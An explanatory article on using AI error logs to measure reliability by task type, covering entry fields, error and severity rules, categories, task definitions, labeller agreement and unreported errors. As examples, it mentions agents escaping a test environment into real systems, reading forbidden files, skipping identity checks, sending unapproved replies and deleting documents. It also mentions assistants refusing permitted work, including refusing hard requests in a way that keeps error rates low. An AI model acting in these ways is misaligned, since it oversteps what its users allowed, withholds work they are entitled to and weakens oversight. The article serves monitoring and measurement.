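# Error logs as a measure of AI reliability by type of task

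## What an AI error log is and what it can measure

An AI error log records the mistakes an AI system has made in real use. An output or action is logged only after a person, or a procedure that people have checked, identifies it as wrong. The system may be a chat assistant that drafts letters, a program that turns a medical consultation into a clinical note, or an agent, which is an AI system that works through a task in several steps and operates other software.

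Organisations keep an AI error log to learn how often a system fails at each type of task, such as summarising documents or finding sources. Users report only the mistakes they notice, so the log usually undercounts them. Organisations also need to compare the count with the amount of work the system did, because the count alone shows little about how often the system fails.

### What an entry contains

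According to *Logging errors and wins*, a module from an online course on AI prompting for journalists, an entry should record the request, what the AI did instead, the category of failure and a guess at the cause. The user should copy the request word for word, because a remembered version loses details needed to diagnose the error. These fields are enough for someone who wants to write better prompts, but estimating reliability takes more. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes also linking each event to the system's version, the amount of use, the corrective action and the severity, which is how much harm the error did or could have done.

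The entry below comes from an invented office team and combines most of these fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 May |
| Task type | Finding sources |
| System and version | Office assistant, April release |
| Request, word for word | "Find three studies since 2022 on what late payment costs small firms. Give links." |
| What the assistant produced | Three references; the third names a real journal, but the journal never published such an article |
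| What it should have produced | Three real studies, or two and a note that it could not find a third |
| Failure category | Invented source |
| Severity | 2 on a scale of 1 to 4: the reference would have misled readers, but the user removed it in time |
| How the error came to light | The user opened the links |
| Who judged it an error | A colleague who searched the journal's index |
| Suspected cause | The request left no room for fewer than three results |
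| Action | The team added "or fewer, if you cannot find three" to its standard request |

The team needs to know how many source searches the assistant ran in the same period. No single entry would include that number, so the team has to get it from another record.

### Event logs, benchmarks and incident databases

An event log is an automatic record of what a system did (inputs, outputs, actions and times), whether right or wrong. It shows how much work the system did and preserves the evidence for each entry in the error log. It does not separate mistakes from successes, so a person has to do that using a definition of error.

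*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a paper on when people should take over from an AI agent, shows how much work goes into identifying and counting errors. It uses archived agent sessions from five software projects. The paper defines an action error as an invalid action or a breach of a necessary precondition, and labels errors only after a review of each session in context. A failed test does not automatically count as an error, since a programmer may run a test to see where it fails. A repeated mistake counts again each time, but several errors of the same type within one decision count as one event.

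The total also changes with the rule for counting errors. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) covers step-by-step records of AI agents doing scientific work, including 124 runs by Anthropic's model Claude. It reports 310 errors in those runs when only explicit faults are counted, such as a tool returning an error or timing out. Adding passages where the agent used words like "mistake" or "let me correct" raises the total for the same runs by about half, to 462. The extra 152 are weaker evidence, because keyword matching can also pick up an agent that has just noticed and repaired its own slip. Someone would need to check the hits behind either total before it could serve as an error log.

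A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that developers use to compare systems. Its advantages over a log are that the tester marks every answer, so finding errors doesn't depend on complaints, and can run the same task many times. But the tasks are not the user's own. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, calls for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and few offices will find a public benchmark that matches their own correspondence. Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on simulated airline customer service and used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

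Public incident databases collect accounts of AI failures from many organisations. They help people find similar cases, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because they do not record how many times the systems worked.

### Reliability, and what a claim about it needs

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function under expected conditions, according to *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021). The international standard that NIST cites adds "for a given time interval". The wording varies, and *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) attributes this mainly to disagreement over what counts as performance, which has no standard measure for AI systems.

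An assistant's reliability depends heavily on the time interval over which it is measured. If an assistant gets one summary in a hundred wrong, the chance that any one summary is right is 0.99, but the chance that a hundred in a row are all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they often are not, as one fault can spoil a whole run of outputs. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* suggests that, for software of this kind, it is often better to measure the interval in calls to the AI than in calendar time. A month without errors is not evidence of reliability if nobody used the assistant that month.

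Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating range and documented evidence.

Whoever keeps the log has to decide in advance which borderline cases count as failures. A summary may leave out a minor point, for example, or an agent may reach the right answer by opening a file it had no permission to read. Pan and colleagues would count the second case as a failure because the process was unacceptable. They would count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and declines to give one. By that standard, the assistant in the May entry would have succeeded if it had returned two studies and said that it had no third.

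The operating range covers who uses the system, on what inputs and with which tools. A log of errors on ten-page memos in English is weak evidence of how the system handles scanned contracts of two hundred pages. Finally, evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it may stop being valid when the supplier changes the model or the team changes its instructions. If an update arrives in the middle of a quarter, the entries from before and after it come from two different systems.

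### Errors and exposure

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use during which errors could have occurred. Exposure is measured in whatever unit suits the system, such as outputs for an office assistant, tool calls (requests to other software) for an agent, or miles for a self-driving car. Each rate applies to a stated task type, system version and period.

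Comparing raw counts can mislead when systems have been used by different amounts, as reports on self-driving cars show. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the reports for December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements, about four times Zoox's 58, but its cars had driven far more miles. Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo.

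The same thing happens on a small scale in an office. The invented team that wrote the May entry serves as the example from here on. It uses one AI assistant for four types of task, and in one quarter its records looked like this:

| Task type | Outputs | Errors users reported | Reported errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,200 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Data extractions | 600 | 9 | 1.5 |
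| Source searches | 300 | 15 | 5.0 |
| Draft replies | 900 | 6 | 0.7 |
| All | 3,000 | 42 | 1.4 |

Users reported more errors in summaries than in data extractions, but they asked for twice as many summaries. Extractions had more error reports per output.

The last column still does not give true error rates, because its numerator includes only the errors that users reported. Users can discover an invented reference by clicking the link, but they can't tell that a summary has dropped an important condition unless they have seen the original. If users noticed and reported only one faulty summary in five, the 12 reports would represent 60 errors, and the true rate for summaries would be 5%, the same as the reported rate for source searches. The share of real errors that a method finds is its detection rate, and the table contains no information about this rate for any of the four tasks.

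A team can get much closer to the true number of errors by checking outputs whether or not anyone has complained. *One note in three* (2026) did this for three AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. Repeated searches flagged possible failures, and a panel rejected about nine in ten. The panel still verified at least one failure in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%). The paper treats this figure as a minimum because the searches may have missed some errors and the panel may have wrongly rejected others.

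Their data also show why an error rate must specify whether it counts failures or faulty notes. For one of the three products, the panel upheld 128 failures in 282 notes, or 0.45 per note. Those failures fell in only 60 of the notes, so 21.3% of notes were faulty. Both figures are correct, but a log that mixes them will mislead anyone comparing one quarter with the next.

### What an average hides

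The team's overall figure of 1.4 reported errors per 100 outputs does not describe any of its work very well. It is less than a third of the figure for source searches and twice the figure for draft replies. It can also change when the assistant has not. Suppose that next quarter the team runs 900 source searches and asks for 300 draft replies, while every other number in the Outputs column stays the same and each task is as error-prone as before. Users would then report 68 errors, and the average would rise from 1.4 to 2.3 per 100. A manager who saw only the average might conclude that the assistant had got worse.

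OpenAI's figures on its own research agents show the same spread in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. Broken down by kind of work, the figures were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026), the company warned that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

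Rabanser and colleagues also argue that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents are both right 90% of the time. If one always fails the same tenth of its tasks and never fails the rest, it scores 1 on every task and therefore 1 overall. If the other fails every task one time in ten, it scores (0.8)², or 0.64, on each. People can work around the first agent's failures by doing those tasks themselves, but they have to check all of the second agent's work.

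An error log seldom allows this calculation, because most real jobs run only once. Sorting the entries by task type recovers some of the missing information by showing whether errors are concentrated in one kind of work or spread across all of them.

### Origins in engineering

Engineers kept failure records of this kind decades before AI office assistants existed. The US military called its version a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. It was Task 104 in the 1980 revision of the general military standard on reliability, and the Navy issued a separate standard for it in July 1985. *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (Reliability Analysis Center, 1992) describes the procedure as a closed loop. Staff document each failure, verify it, find the root cause, choose a corrective action and check whether it worked. If they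 decide to do nothing, they record why. *MIL-HDBK-2155, Military Handbook* (1995), which replaced the Navy standard, states that the purpose of the corrective actions is to prevent repeat failures.

Much of this carries over to AI. The report on a failed part had to include the symptoms, the test conditions and, where applicable, how long the item had been operating, which is a measure of exposure. Verification is harder to transfer. An engineer could confirm a fault by reproducing it or by pointing to a leak or a broken component. An AI assistant may answer the same request differently the next time, so failing to reproduce an error is weak evidence that it didn't happen. The saved request and output have to take the place of physical evidence.

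FRACAS also had a narrower purpose than many people now expect of an error log. The 1980 standard classed it as an engineering task for finding and correcting defects, and gave much of the work of predicting and demonstrating reliability figures to separate "accounting" tasks. Such a log can be excellent for guiding repairs but useless for calculating failure rates, unless the team also records exposure, meaning how much the system was used.

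### What a log is for

Estimating reliability is one use of an error log, and it depends on exposure and on some knowledge of the errors that nobody reported.

A second use is calibrating trust, which means relying on the system as much as its record on a given task justifies. The invented team might decide to open every link in a source search but read draft replies more quickly. To make that decision, the team needs error figures by task type and by severity, since a rare mistake in a reply to a customer may do more harm than a common one in an internal note.

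The log can also serve as evidence of oversight. An auditor may ask whether people really supervised the system, and some laws require organisations to keep logs. For this purpose, the useful entries record who judged the output, when, and what they did about it, including each override, where a reviewer rejected or changed an output before it took effect. But from the team's 42 reports, an auditor can tell only that users caught 42 mistakes, not how many of the other 2,958 outputs anyone read. To show that, the team would also need to record the checks that found nothing wrong.

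## Deciding what to record: errors, severity and task types

An error rate is of little use if it depends on who reviewed the work. If a summary leaves out a payment deadline, for example, one colleague may log an error while another considers the deadline a detail and logs nothing. A team that writes its rules before it starts counting can settle most such cases once, and can later show an auditor which rule it applied.

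### What counts as an error

User dissatisfaction is an unreliable sign of error, because users miss many errors and complain about things that are not errors. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for designers of AI products, gives the example of a calendar app that creates an event from a friend's flight confirmation. The app is working as its designers intended, but it may annoy a user who did not want the event.

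A reviewer's own taste is also a poor test of whether a reply contains an error. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions of real programming work for episodes in which an AI agent went against a programmer's instructions or intentions and the programmer objected. A second check rejected nearly half of the 29,896 candidates. One recurring fault was that the model had flagged behaviour as inappropriate although the programmer had shown no sign of minding. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, so a colleague who would have worded a reply differently should edit it without logging an error.

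The invented team therefore logs an error only when someone can point to what the output or action conflicts with, such as the request, the source document or a written policy.

| What happened | The team's rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Error if the source or a reliable reference contradicts it | An extraction gives £1,450; the invoice says £1,540 |
| Ignored instruction | Error, even if the result is useful | The user asked for 150 words and got 400 |
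| Omission | Error if the missing point could change what the reader does | A contract summary drops the notice period |
| Unsupported source | Error if the source does not exist or does not support the claim | The invented article in the May entry |
| Unauthorised action | Error, whether or not harm followed | The assistant sends a reply that the user asked it only to draft |
| Right result, bad process | Error if the assistant broke a rule or skipped a required check | The assistant gives the right total but skips the required check against the purchase order |
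| Justified refusal | No error; counted separately | The assistant returns two studies and says it found no third |
| Unjustified refusal | Error | The assistant declines to summarise a public report because it is "confidential" |

The rule on omissions is the hardest to apply, because every summary leaves something out. It is easier to apply when the team lists the points a summary must keep, which for contracts are the parties, sums, deadlines and conditions.

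A correct result can hide a serious fault in the process. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so nobody was harmed, but they still treat it as a violation because anyone who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut. A reviewer who saw only the changed booking would find nothing wrong, so the team can record such violations only where its event log includes the assistant's steps.

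Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. This is hard to apply because, as they point out, a system's stated reasoning may be a fluent explanation produced after the fact, not how it reached the answer. An office team can log skipped checks and forbidden file access with some confidence, because both leave traces, but it should be more cautious about logging bad reasoning.

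Refusals need to be counted separately from errors. Rabanser and colleagues tell their automated judge that an agent is correct to refuse a customer's request for a cancellation that policy forbids. But an assistant that declined every hard request could keep its error rate low while being of little use. The team therefore reports the number of refusals next to the error rate and checks some of them to see whether they were justified.

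The team also needs a rule for how many entries to record for one bad output. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) extracted 1,196 failures from 467 reports and code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. They kept distinct faults apart and merged repeated descriptions of the same one. The team does the same, and records an error's consequences in the same entry as the error. If the assistant misreads an invoice date and then works out the wrong due date from it, the team records one entry. If it also misreads the supplier's name, the team adds a second entry for the same output.

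### Choosing error categories

A category tells the team what kind of error keeps happening. Three published schemes show how much the choice depends on the purpose.

| Scheme | Categories | What they describe | Where the invented article in the May entry would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Logging errors and wins* | 5 | Faults a user can see | Hallucination |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 12, plus "no error" | Technical faults and harms in an agent's run | Logic error or task failure |
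| Pan and colleagues | 4 levels | The part of the system where the failure arose | Level 1, technical component |

The five categories in *Logging errors and wins* are hallucination (invented content), instruction ignored, wrong tool selected, incomplete execution, and context lost between steps. A user can learn them in a minute, and each suggests a different repair. None of them covers a privacy breach or a deleted file.

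Rabanser and colleagues wrote their list for a language model that judges records of agents at work. Some labels cover technical problems, such as timeouts, failed calls to other software and exceeded usage limits. Others cover harm, including exposed personal information, unauthorised access and destructive operations. The list suits an agent that can change bookings or delete data. It would work badly for the invented team, because nearly all wrong facts, omissions and ignored instructions would fall under "logic error" or "task failure".

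Pan and colleagues sort failures by where they arise, which helps an engineer choose a control:

- Level 1 is a technical component, for example a model that makes an unsupported statement. Source checks can help here.
- Level 2 is the agent's working loop. The agent picks the wrong tool, skips a validation step or retries without limit.
- Level 3 is conduct outside what the agent was authorised to do. Narrower permissions are one remedy.
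- Level 4 is the network and its governance, as when several agents lose information in passing work to one another, or human oversight is weak.

One incident can involve all four levels. In their example from cybersecurity tests, an agent found a route out of its test environment (level 1), continued past the intended boundary (level 2), affected real systems (level 3) and exposed weak oversight of the test (level 4). A log that uses these levels should therefore let the reviewer tick more than one.

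Some users want much finer distinctions. Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, proposes 22 patterns and argues that "hallucination" lumps six of them together. One of the six is filling a gap with plausible invention, and another is importing an irrelevant association from training data. Beyer says these need different remedies, because more source material may help with the first and make the second worse. But the list comes from one person's legal research project, written up with the AI model involved, and Beyer invites others to test it. The patterns are also hard to apply in practice. The user who found the invented article in May could see that it did not exist, but not which mechanism had produced it.

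It is easier to record the visible fault and its suspected cause in separate fields. Tang and colleagues did this and allowed "cannot determine" as a cause. They needed it for 27% of episodes, and for about half of those in which an agent had written faulty code. When two researchers labelled the same 100 episodes, they agreed on the visible fault in 79% of cases and on the cause in 65%.

The cause may also lie outside the AI system. Li and colleagues compare two agents. One keeps retrying a failed call without using the error message, and the other sends a valid request to a service that has changed. The user sees a failed task in both cases, but only the first agent is at fault. The team picks the cause from a short list: the assistant, the request, the source material, another system, or cannot determine.

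### Building the categories from real cases

*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes writing detailed error categories before looking at any data as a common mistake. Teams that do this tend to look for the failures they expected. Teams have to define an error first, but the categories can wait until someone has read a sample of outputs.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe a procedure for deciding which errors to record. Someone who knows the subject reads a varied sample of cases and writes a free-form note on whatever went wrong. They suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each case, because early errors often cause later ones. The reader then groups similar notes, names the groups and counts the notes in each. The reader continues until new cases neither reveal new kinds of failure nor change the existing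 ones. Husain and Shankar recommend annotating at least 30 cases by hand before looking at suggestions from an AI agent, and consider roughly 100 varied cases a reasonable pool.

The invented team might read 25 outputs of each task type and write notes such as "left out the deadline", "dropped the condition on the discount" and "took the net figure for the total". The first two are omissions, and the third is a misread value. The notes should be this specific because the team couldn't group errors recorded only as "bad summary".

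Once a person has written 30 to 50 notes, a language model can propose the groups, but someone has to check them. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". A model may file their complaints under "performance issues", and the team would then miss a recurring problem with slow responses.

Li and colleagues merged labels that described the same mechanism and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic sign or remedy. They kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or repair. Tang and colleagues also considered frequency, and merged "inconsistent instruction" into "underspecified instruction" partly because it accounted for only 0.11% of cases. Both groups had far more data than an office team will collect in a year, so the team should expect to have fewer categories than either.

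Whenever the categories change, someone must relabel the old entries, as Li and colleagues did after every addition, split or merger. Suppose that in August the team splits "unsupported source" into "source does not exist" and "source exists but does not support the claim". If it doesn't relabel the old entries, the log will seem to show a new kind of error appearing in August. An "other" category is also useful, provided someone reads its entries.

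### Setting a severity scale

Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. Their error rates are the same, but anyone would prefer the first agent because its errors do less harm.

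The invented team uses four levels:

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone can fix it in moments, and it would mislead nobody | A draft reply uses the wrong date format, but the date is still clear |
| 2 | It would mislead a reader or cause some rework, with no lasting loss | A source search returns an invented article |
| 3 | It would cause a financial loss or a wrong decision that people could reverse with effort | An extraction takes the wrong total, and the team overpays a supplier |
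| 4 | It would cause serious harm, or harm that nobody could undo | A reply sends one customer's bank details to another |

The rating reflects the harm that would plausibly have followed if nobody had stepped in. The invented article in May stays at 2 even though the user caught it, and a separate field records that it never reached a reader. Without that field, an assistant whose users are careful would appear harmless. The rating is limited to plausible harm because almost any error could lead to disaster in theory. Rabanser and colleagues similarly instruct their automated judge to distinguish actual impact from the theoretical worst case.

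It is often easier to judge whether people can reverse the damage than how bad it is. Tang and colleagues based their severity scale on reversibility. In 90.5% of episodes, the programmer lost only effort or trust. The agent caused easily reversed damage in 8.4% of episodes and damage that was hard to reverse in 11 of the 16,118. Even so, the two researchers chose the same severity only 71% of the time, so a scale needs worked examples as well as definitions.

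Severity labels can mislead. Rabanser and colleagues have their judge score errors from 0 to 10 in five bands, from informational to critical. When they calculate harm, they regroup the scores into three bands, and errors that the judge called "medium" become "low". *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study of serious failures in Microsoft's service for running AI models, uses a company scale on which 0 is the most critical and 4 the least. The scale also has a level 2.5, for incidents with as much impact as level 2 that staff resolved during business hours, so it mixes an incident's harm with when it was fixed. A team should print the definitions wherever it reports severity and record the timing in a separate field.

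The team will later use severity ratings to weigh the harm errors cause against the effort of checking, so reviewers should not lower a rating because the error was easy to find.

### Dividing the work into task types

A name such as "summaries" or "charts" is too broad to define a task. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a benchmark of office work, compares its test of questions about documents with another called OfficeQA Pro, on which leading systems score far lower. In OfficeQA Pro, a system must first find the relevant facts in an archive of US Treasury documents, whereas IB² supplies a packet of about thirty pages that is sure to contain them. An office that logged both kinds of work as "document questions" would get a combined error rate that was inaccurate for each.

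Stenstrom and colleagues describe each kind of task by the activity, the setting, the required product and the result they evaluate. Applied to the invented team, that gives:

| Task type | Activity and setting | Required product | What a reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Condensing one attached report or contract | Half a page | Every statement matches the document, and no listed point is missing |
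| Data extractions | Copying named values from invoices and forms | One spreadsheet row | Each value matches the original |
| Source searches | Finding published studies, with web search | Up to three references with links | Each study exists and supports the stated point |
| Draft replies | Answering a customer's email, using the team's policy pages | A draft for the user to edit | Facts and promises match the policy, and the draft follows the request |

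The team could divide the task types more finely, for example by separating contracts from newsletters. The setting can matter as much as the subject. Tang and colleagues found that breaches of explicit instructions made up 49% of episodes when programmers worked with agents through typed commands, and 32% when they worked inside a code editor. The two groups also used different agents and did different work, so the setting may not be the cause, but a combined figure would hide the difference.

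However, finer types contain fewer outputs, and small numbers are easy to misread. If the team divides its 300 source searches into 15 topics of 20, and each search has a 5% chance of being faulty whatever its topic, it should expect an average of one faulty search per topic. But the chance that a given topic has none is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so about five of the 15 topics would have no faulty searches by chance alone.

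A sensible compromise is to start with a few broad task types and record finer details, such as language, length and file format, in separate fields. The team can split a type later if its parts fail in different ways or need different checks, and if each part has enough outputs to estimate an error rate. Splitting works only if the event log records those details for every output, including the good ones, because each part needs its own exposure figure.

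Choosing how to divide the work after seeing the errors is risky because, with enough ways to divide it, some small group will appear very unreliable by chance. The team should treat such a result as a suspicion and test it on the next quarter's outputs.

### The fields of an entry

The table below shows a full entry. If the system keeps an event log, a program can copy the first six fields from it, and the user confirms the task type. A person fills in the remaining fields.

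| Field | What goes in it | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Output number | The output's identifier in the event log | Finding the original record, and counting faulty outputs separately from errors |
| Date and time | When the assistant produced the output | Rates for a stated period |
| Task type | One of the defined types, plus details such as file format | Rates for each type of task |
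| System version | Model, provider, settings, tools and standing instructions | Comparing performance before and after a change |
| Prompt | The request word for word, with any attachments | Running the request again, and telling a vague request from a clear one that the assistant ignored |
| Output | The text or action before anyone corrected it | A fresh judgement by a second person |
| Error and evidence | What was wrong, and the document or rule that shows it | Settling disputes and relabelling old entries |
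| Category | The visible fault | Finding faults that recur |
| Who found it, and how | A user, a customer, a sampled review or an automatic check | Comparing ways of finding errors, and estimating how many each one misses |
| Who judged it | Name or role, and date | Testing whether people label alike, and showing that someone reviewed the output |
| Severity | 1 to 4, and whether the error took effect | Separate rates for serious errors |
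| Suspected cause | One item from the cause list, including "cannot determine" | Choosing a repair |
| Correction | What the person did with this output, and any change to the process | Counting overrides, and checking whether a repair worked |

The version field needs more than the model's name. Stenstrom and colleagues ran the same model on the same 128 tasks through two hosting companies. It scored 26.12 through the first and 62.25 through the second. They later found that the first company rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks needed thirteen, and that the second cut off long answers. In a log that recorded only the model's name, both sets of results would have appeared to come from the same system.

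A field left blank when a session is recorded cannot be filled in later. The agent's identity is missing from 9,114 (44%) of the sessions that Tang and colleagues collected, because the software that exported them did not record it. The software also never recorded which model an agent ran on, and this was one reason the researchers did not compare models.

Recording how each error was found can show whether monitoring works. Ranganathan and colleagues could report that automatic checks detected 115 of their 156 incidents before any customer did.

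*Logging errors and wins* recommends writing the entry immediately, while the session is still open, and noting how long it had been running and what material the assistant had already loaded. Entries for agents need more fields. Pan and colleagues list the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the changes it made to its memory, the permissions it checked and any effects outside the system. A verbatim record will often contain personal data, and Pan and colleagues accept that an organisation may protect sensitive content as long as enough remains to reconstruct what happened. The team could keep the full prompt in a restricted folder and link to it from the log.

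### Testing whether two people label alike

If two colleagues apply the rules differently, the error rate will move whenever one of them goes on holiday. The way to find out is to have both label the same outputs independently and compare the results. Suppose they each judge the same 100 outputs:

| | Second person: error | Second person: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: error | 10 | 5 | 15 |
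| First person: fine | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But most outputs are fine, so two people who labelled at random would also agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each person called 15% of the outputs errors and 85% fine. If they had assigned these labels at random, both would have said "error" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the outputs and "fine" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Chance agreement is therefore 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

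By convention, a kappa above 0.6 counts as "substantial" agreement. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), which sorted the failures of AI systems that repair software, uses that threshold and reports values of 0.72 to 0.77. The invented pair only just pass, but the table shows that they agreed on only 10 of the 20 outputs that at least one of them called errors.

Kappa has two weaknesses that matter for error logs. First, it falls when errors are rare. If the pair had agreed on 2 errors and 88 good outputs, with the same 10 disagreements, they would still have agreed 90% of the time, but kappa would have been only about 0.23. Tang and colleagues reported plain percentages for this reason. Second, kappa can miss a consistent difference in strictness. If all 10 disagreements in the original example had been outputs that only the first person called errors, kappa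 would have been almost unchanged at about 0.62, even though the first person would have reported an error rate of 20% and the second 10%. The team should look at the whole table, including the totals, as well as kappa.

Shared written rules greatly improve agreement between the people labelling errors. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), a set of faulty documents for testing AI repair tools, had two people label 168 faults without a shared list of categories. One used 22 labels and the other 120. Even after the study merged labels with the same meaning, kappa was only 0.34. Li and colleagues had a similar kappa in a pilot, roughly 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. In their final checks, two people working independently reached between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the field and the source of the cases.

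Ranganathan and colleagues report one of the highest agreement figures, a kappa of 0.89. They assigned each of the 156 high-severity incidents in their AI service from April to June 2025 to one of four causes. Failures of the software that runs the models accounted for about 60%, infrastructure for 20%, model configuration for 16% and operations for 4%. Two people first labelled about a fifth of the incidents with a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each, and if an incident had several causes, they chose the one that appeared earliest in its summary. The researchers calculated the kappa by having 31 incidents labelled again.

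That figure is based on few cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00. If the 31 incidents had the same mix of causes as the full set, 29 matching labels would give about 0.89, and 28 would give 0.83. The task was also easier in one respect than the invented team's. Everyone already knew the service had failed, and the engineers only had to say why, usually with the help of technical records. Deciding whether a summary has left out something important is a different kind of judgement, and a team cannot assume it will agree as well.

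The invented team should therefore run its own test and calculate agreement separately for whether an output is an error, its category and its severity. The two people should save their labels before discussing them, because agreement reached in discussion doesn't show how they would label alone. They can then rewrite the rules that caused disagreements and repeat the test on new outputs, since they will remember their decisions about the old ones.

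## Finding the errors that users do not report

Labelling rules help only with outputs that someone examines. In many offices, people examine only the outputs that users complained about. These are a biased sample, because users report some kinds of error far more often than others.

### Why errors go unreported

An error enters the log only if a user sees it, recognises it as an error and bothers to report it. Hospitals face the same problem with incidents that harm patients, and the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has measured how many they miss.

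For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, investigators asked hospitals whether their own systems contained harm events the investigators had already identified among patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals answered for 266 events. Their systems had missed 49% of these, and the investigators couldn't tell for another 16%. In 2012, HHS OIG had found 86% missing.

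The most common reason, which applied to 46% of the missed events, was that staff did not consider them to be harm. They explained these events as known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. Similarly, a user in an office who knows that the assistant often muddles dates may correct one without thinking of it as an error to report.

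Even serious errors can go unreported. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, hospital staff in the research behind the 2012 findings had voluntarily reported none of the "never events", the grave errors that hospitals should always be able to prevent.

Reports can also be lost after someone has made them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals passed on five of the 15 recorded events in its sample that they were required to report to an outside authority. The numbers are small, but a team that relies on managers to log the errors users tell them about should also expect to lose some reports.

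Experiments with AI assistants show similar gaps. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. A list of requirements stayed on the screen beside the assistant's answer, and two of the three answers broke one requirement. When the assistant answered straight away, people later said they had noticed the fault in 50% of the faulty answers, but they had described it in their requests for changes in only 38%. The 50% may be too high, because the researchers explained the fault before asking whether people had noticed it. The instructions also told people to compare each answer with the requirements, so busy office workers may well notice fewer faults.

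How often people notice an error depends on what kind it is. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues found that six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a statement that contradicted its source. People had to open the source to catch the contradiction. The invented team's users also have to open the source to notice that a summary has left something out.

In half of the experiment, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it answered. People then accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% when it asked nothing. A new release that asks more questions could therefore reduce complaints without reducing errors.

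Even people who know that AI makes mistakes don't check its output consistently. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, which will miss errors that look plausible. Others skipped checking because the task was unimportant, because they trusted the system or because checking used up the time they had hoped to save. One respondent checked at first but became less careful as their trust grew. If a whole team does this, the team's log will show fewer errors each month even if the assistant has not improved.

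Fear of blame probably hides some errors too, although none of these studies measured it. Some people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues checked their work to avoid looking stupid in front of coworkers. Someone with that worry has little reason to log an error they have already sent to a client. The invented team lets people report under their role instead of their name, and its managers do not use the log in appraisals.

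### Five ways of looking

A team has other ways to learn about errors, and each has its own detection rate, the share of real errors that it finds.

| Way of looking | Main cost | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | A little time from each user | Plausible errors, unchecked work, and errors that users fix without telling anyone |
| Review sample | Reviewers' time on every output drawn, good or bad | Rare errors, and errors that the reviewer lacks the knowledge or documents to see |
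| Delayed outcomes | Weeks or months of waiting, and work to trace each problem back to an output | Errors that had no visible consequence |
| Seeded errors | Time to write, track and remove the planted mistakes | All real errors, because this method only measures how well people or programs find planted ones |
| Automated judge | Outputs that people have labelled for comparison, then a small charge per output | Faults that its instructions do not cover, and errors spread over several steps |

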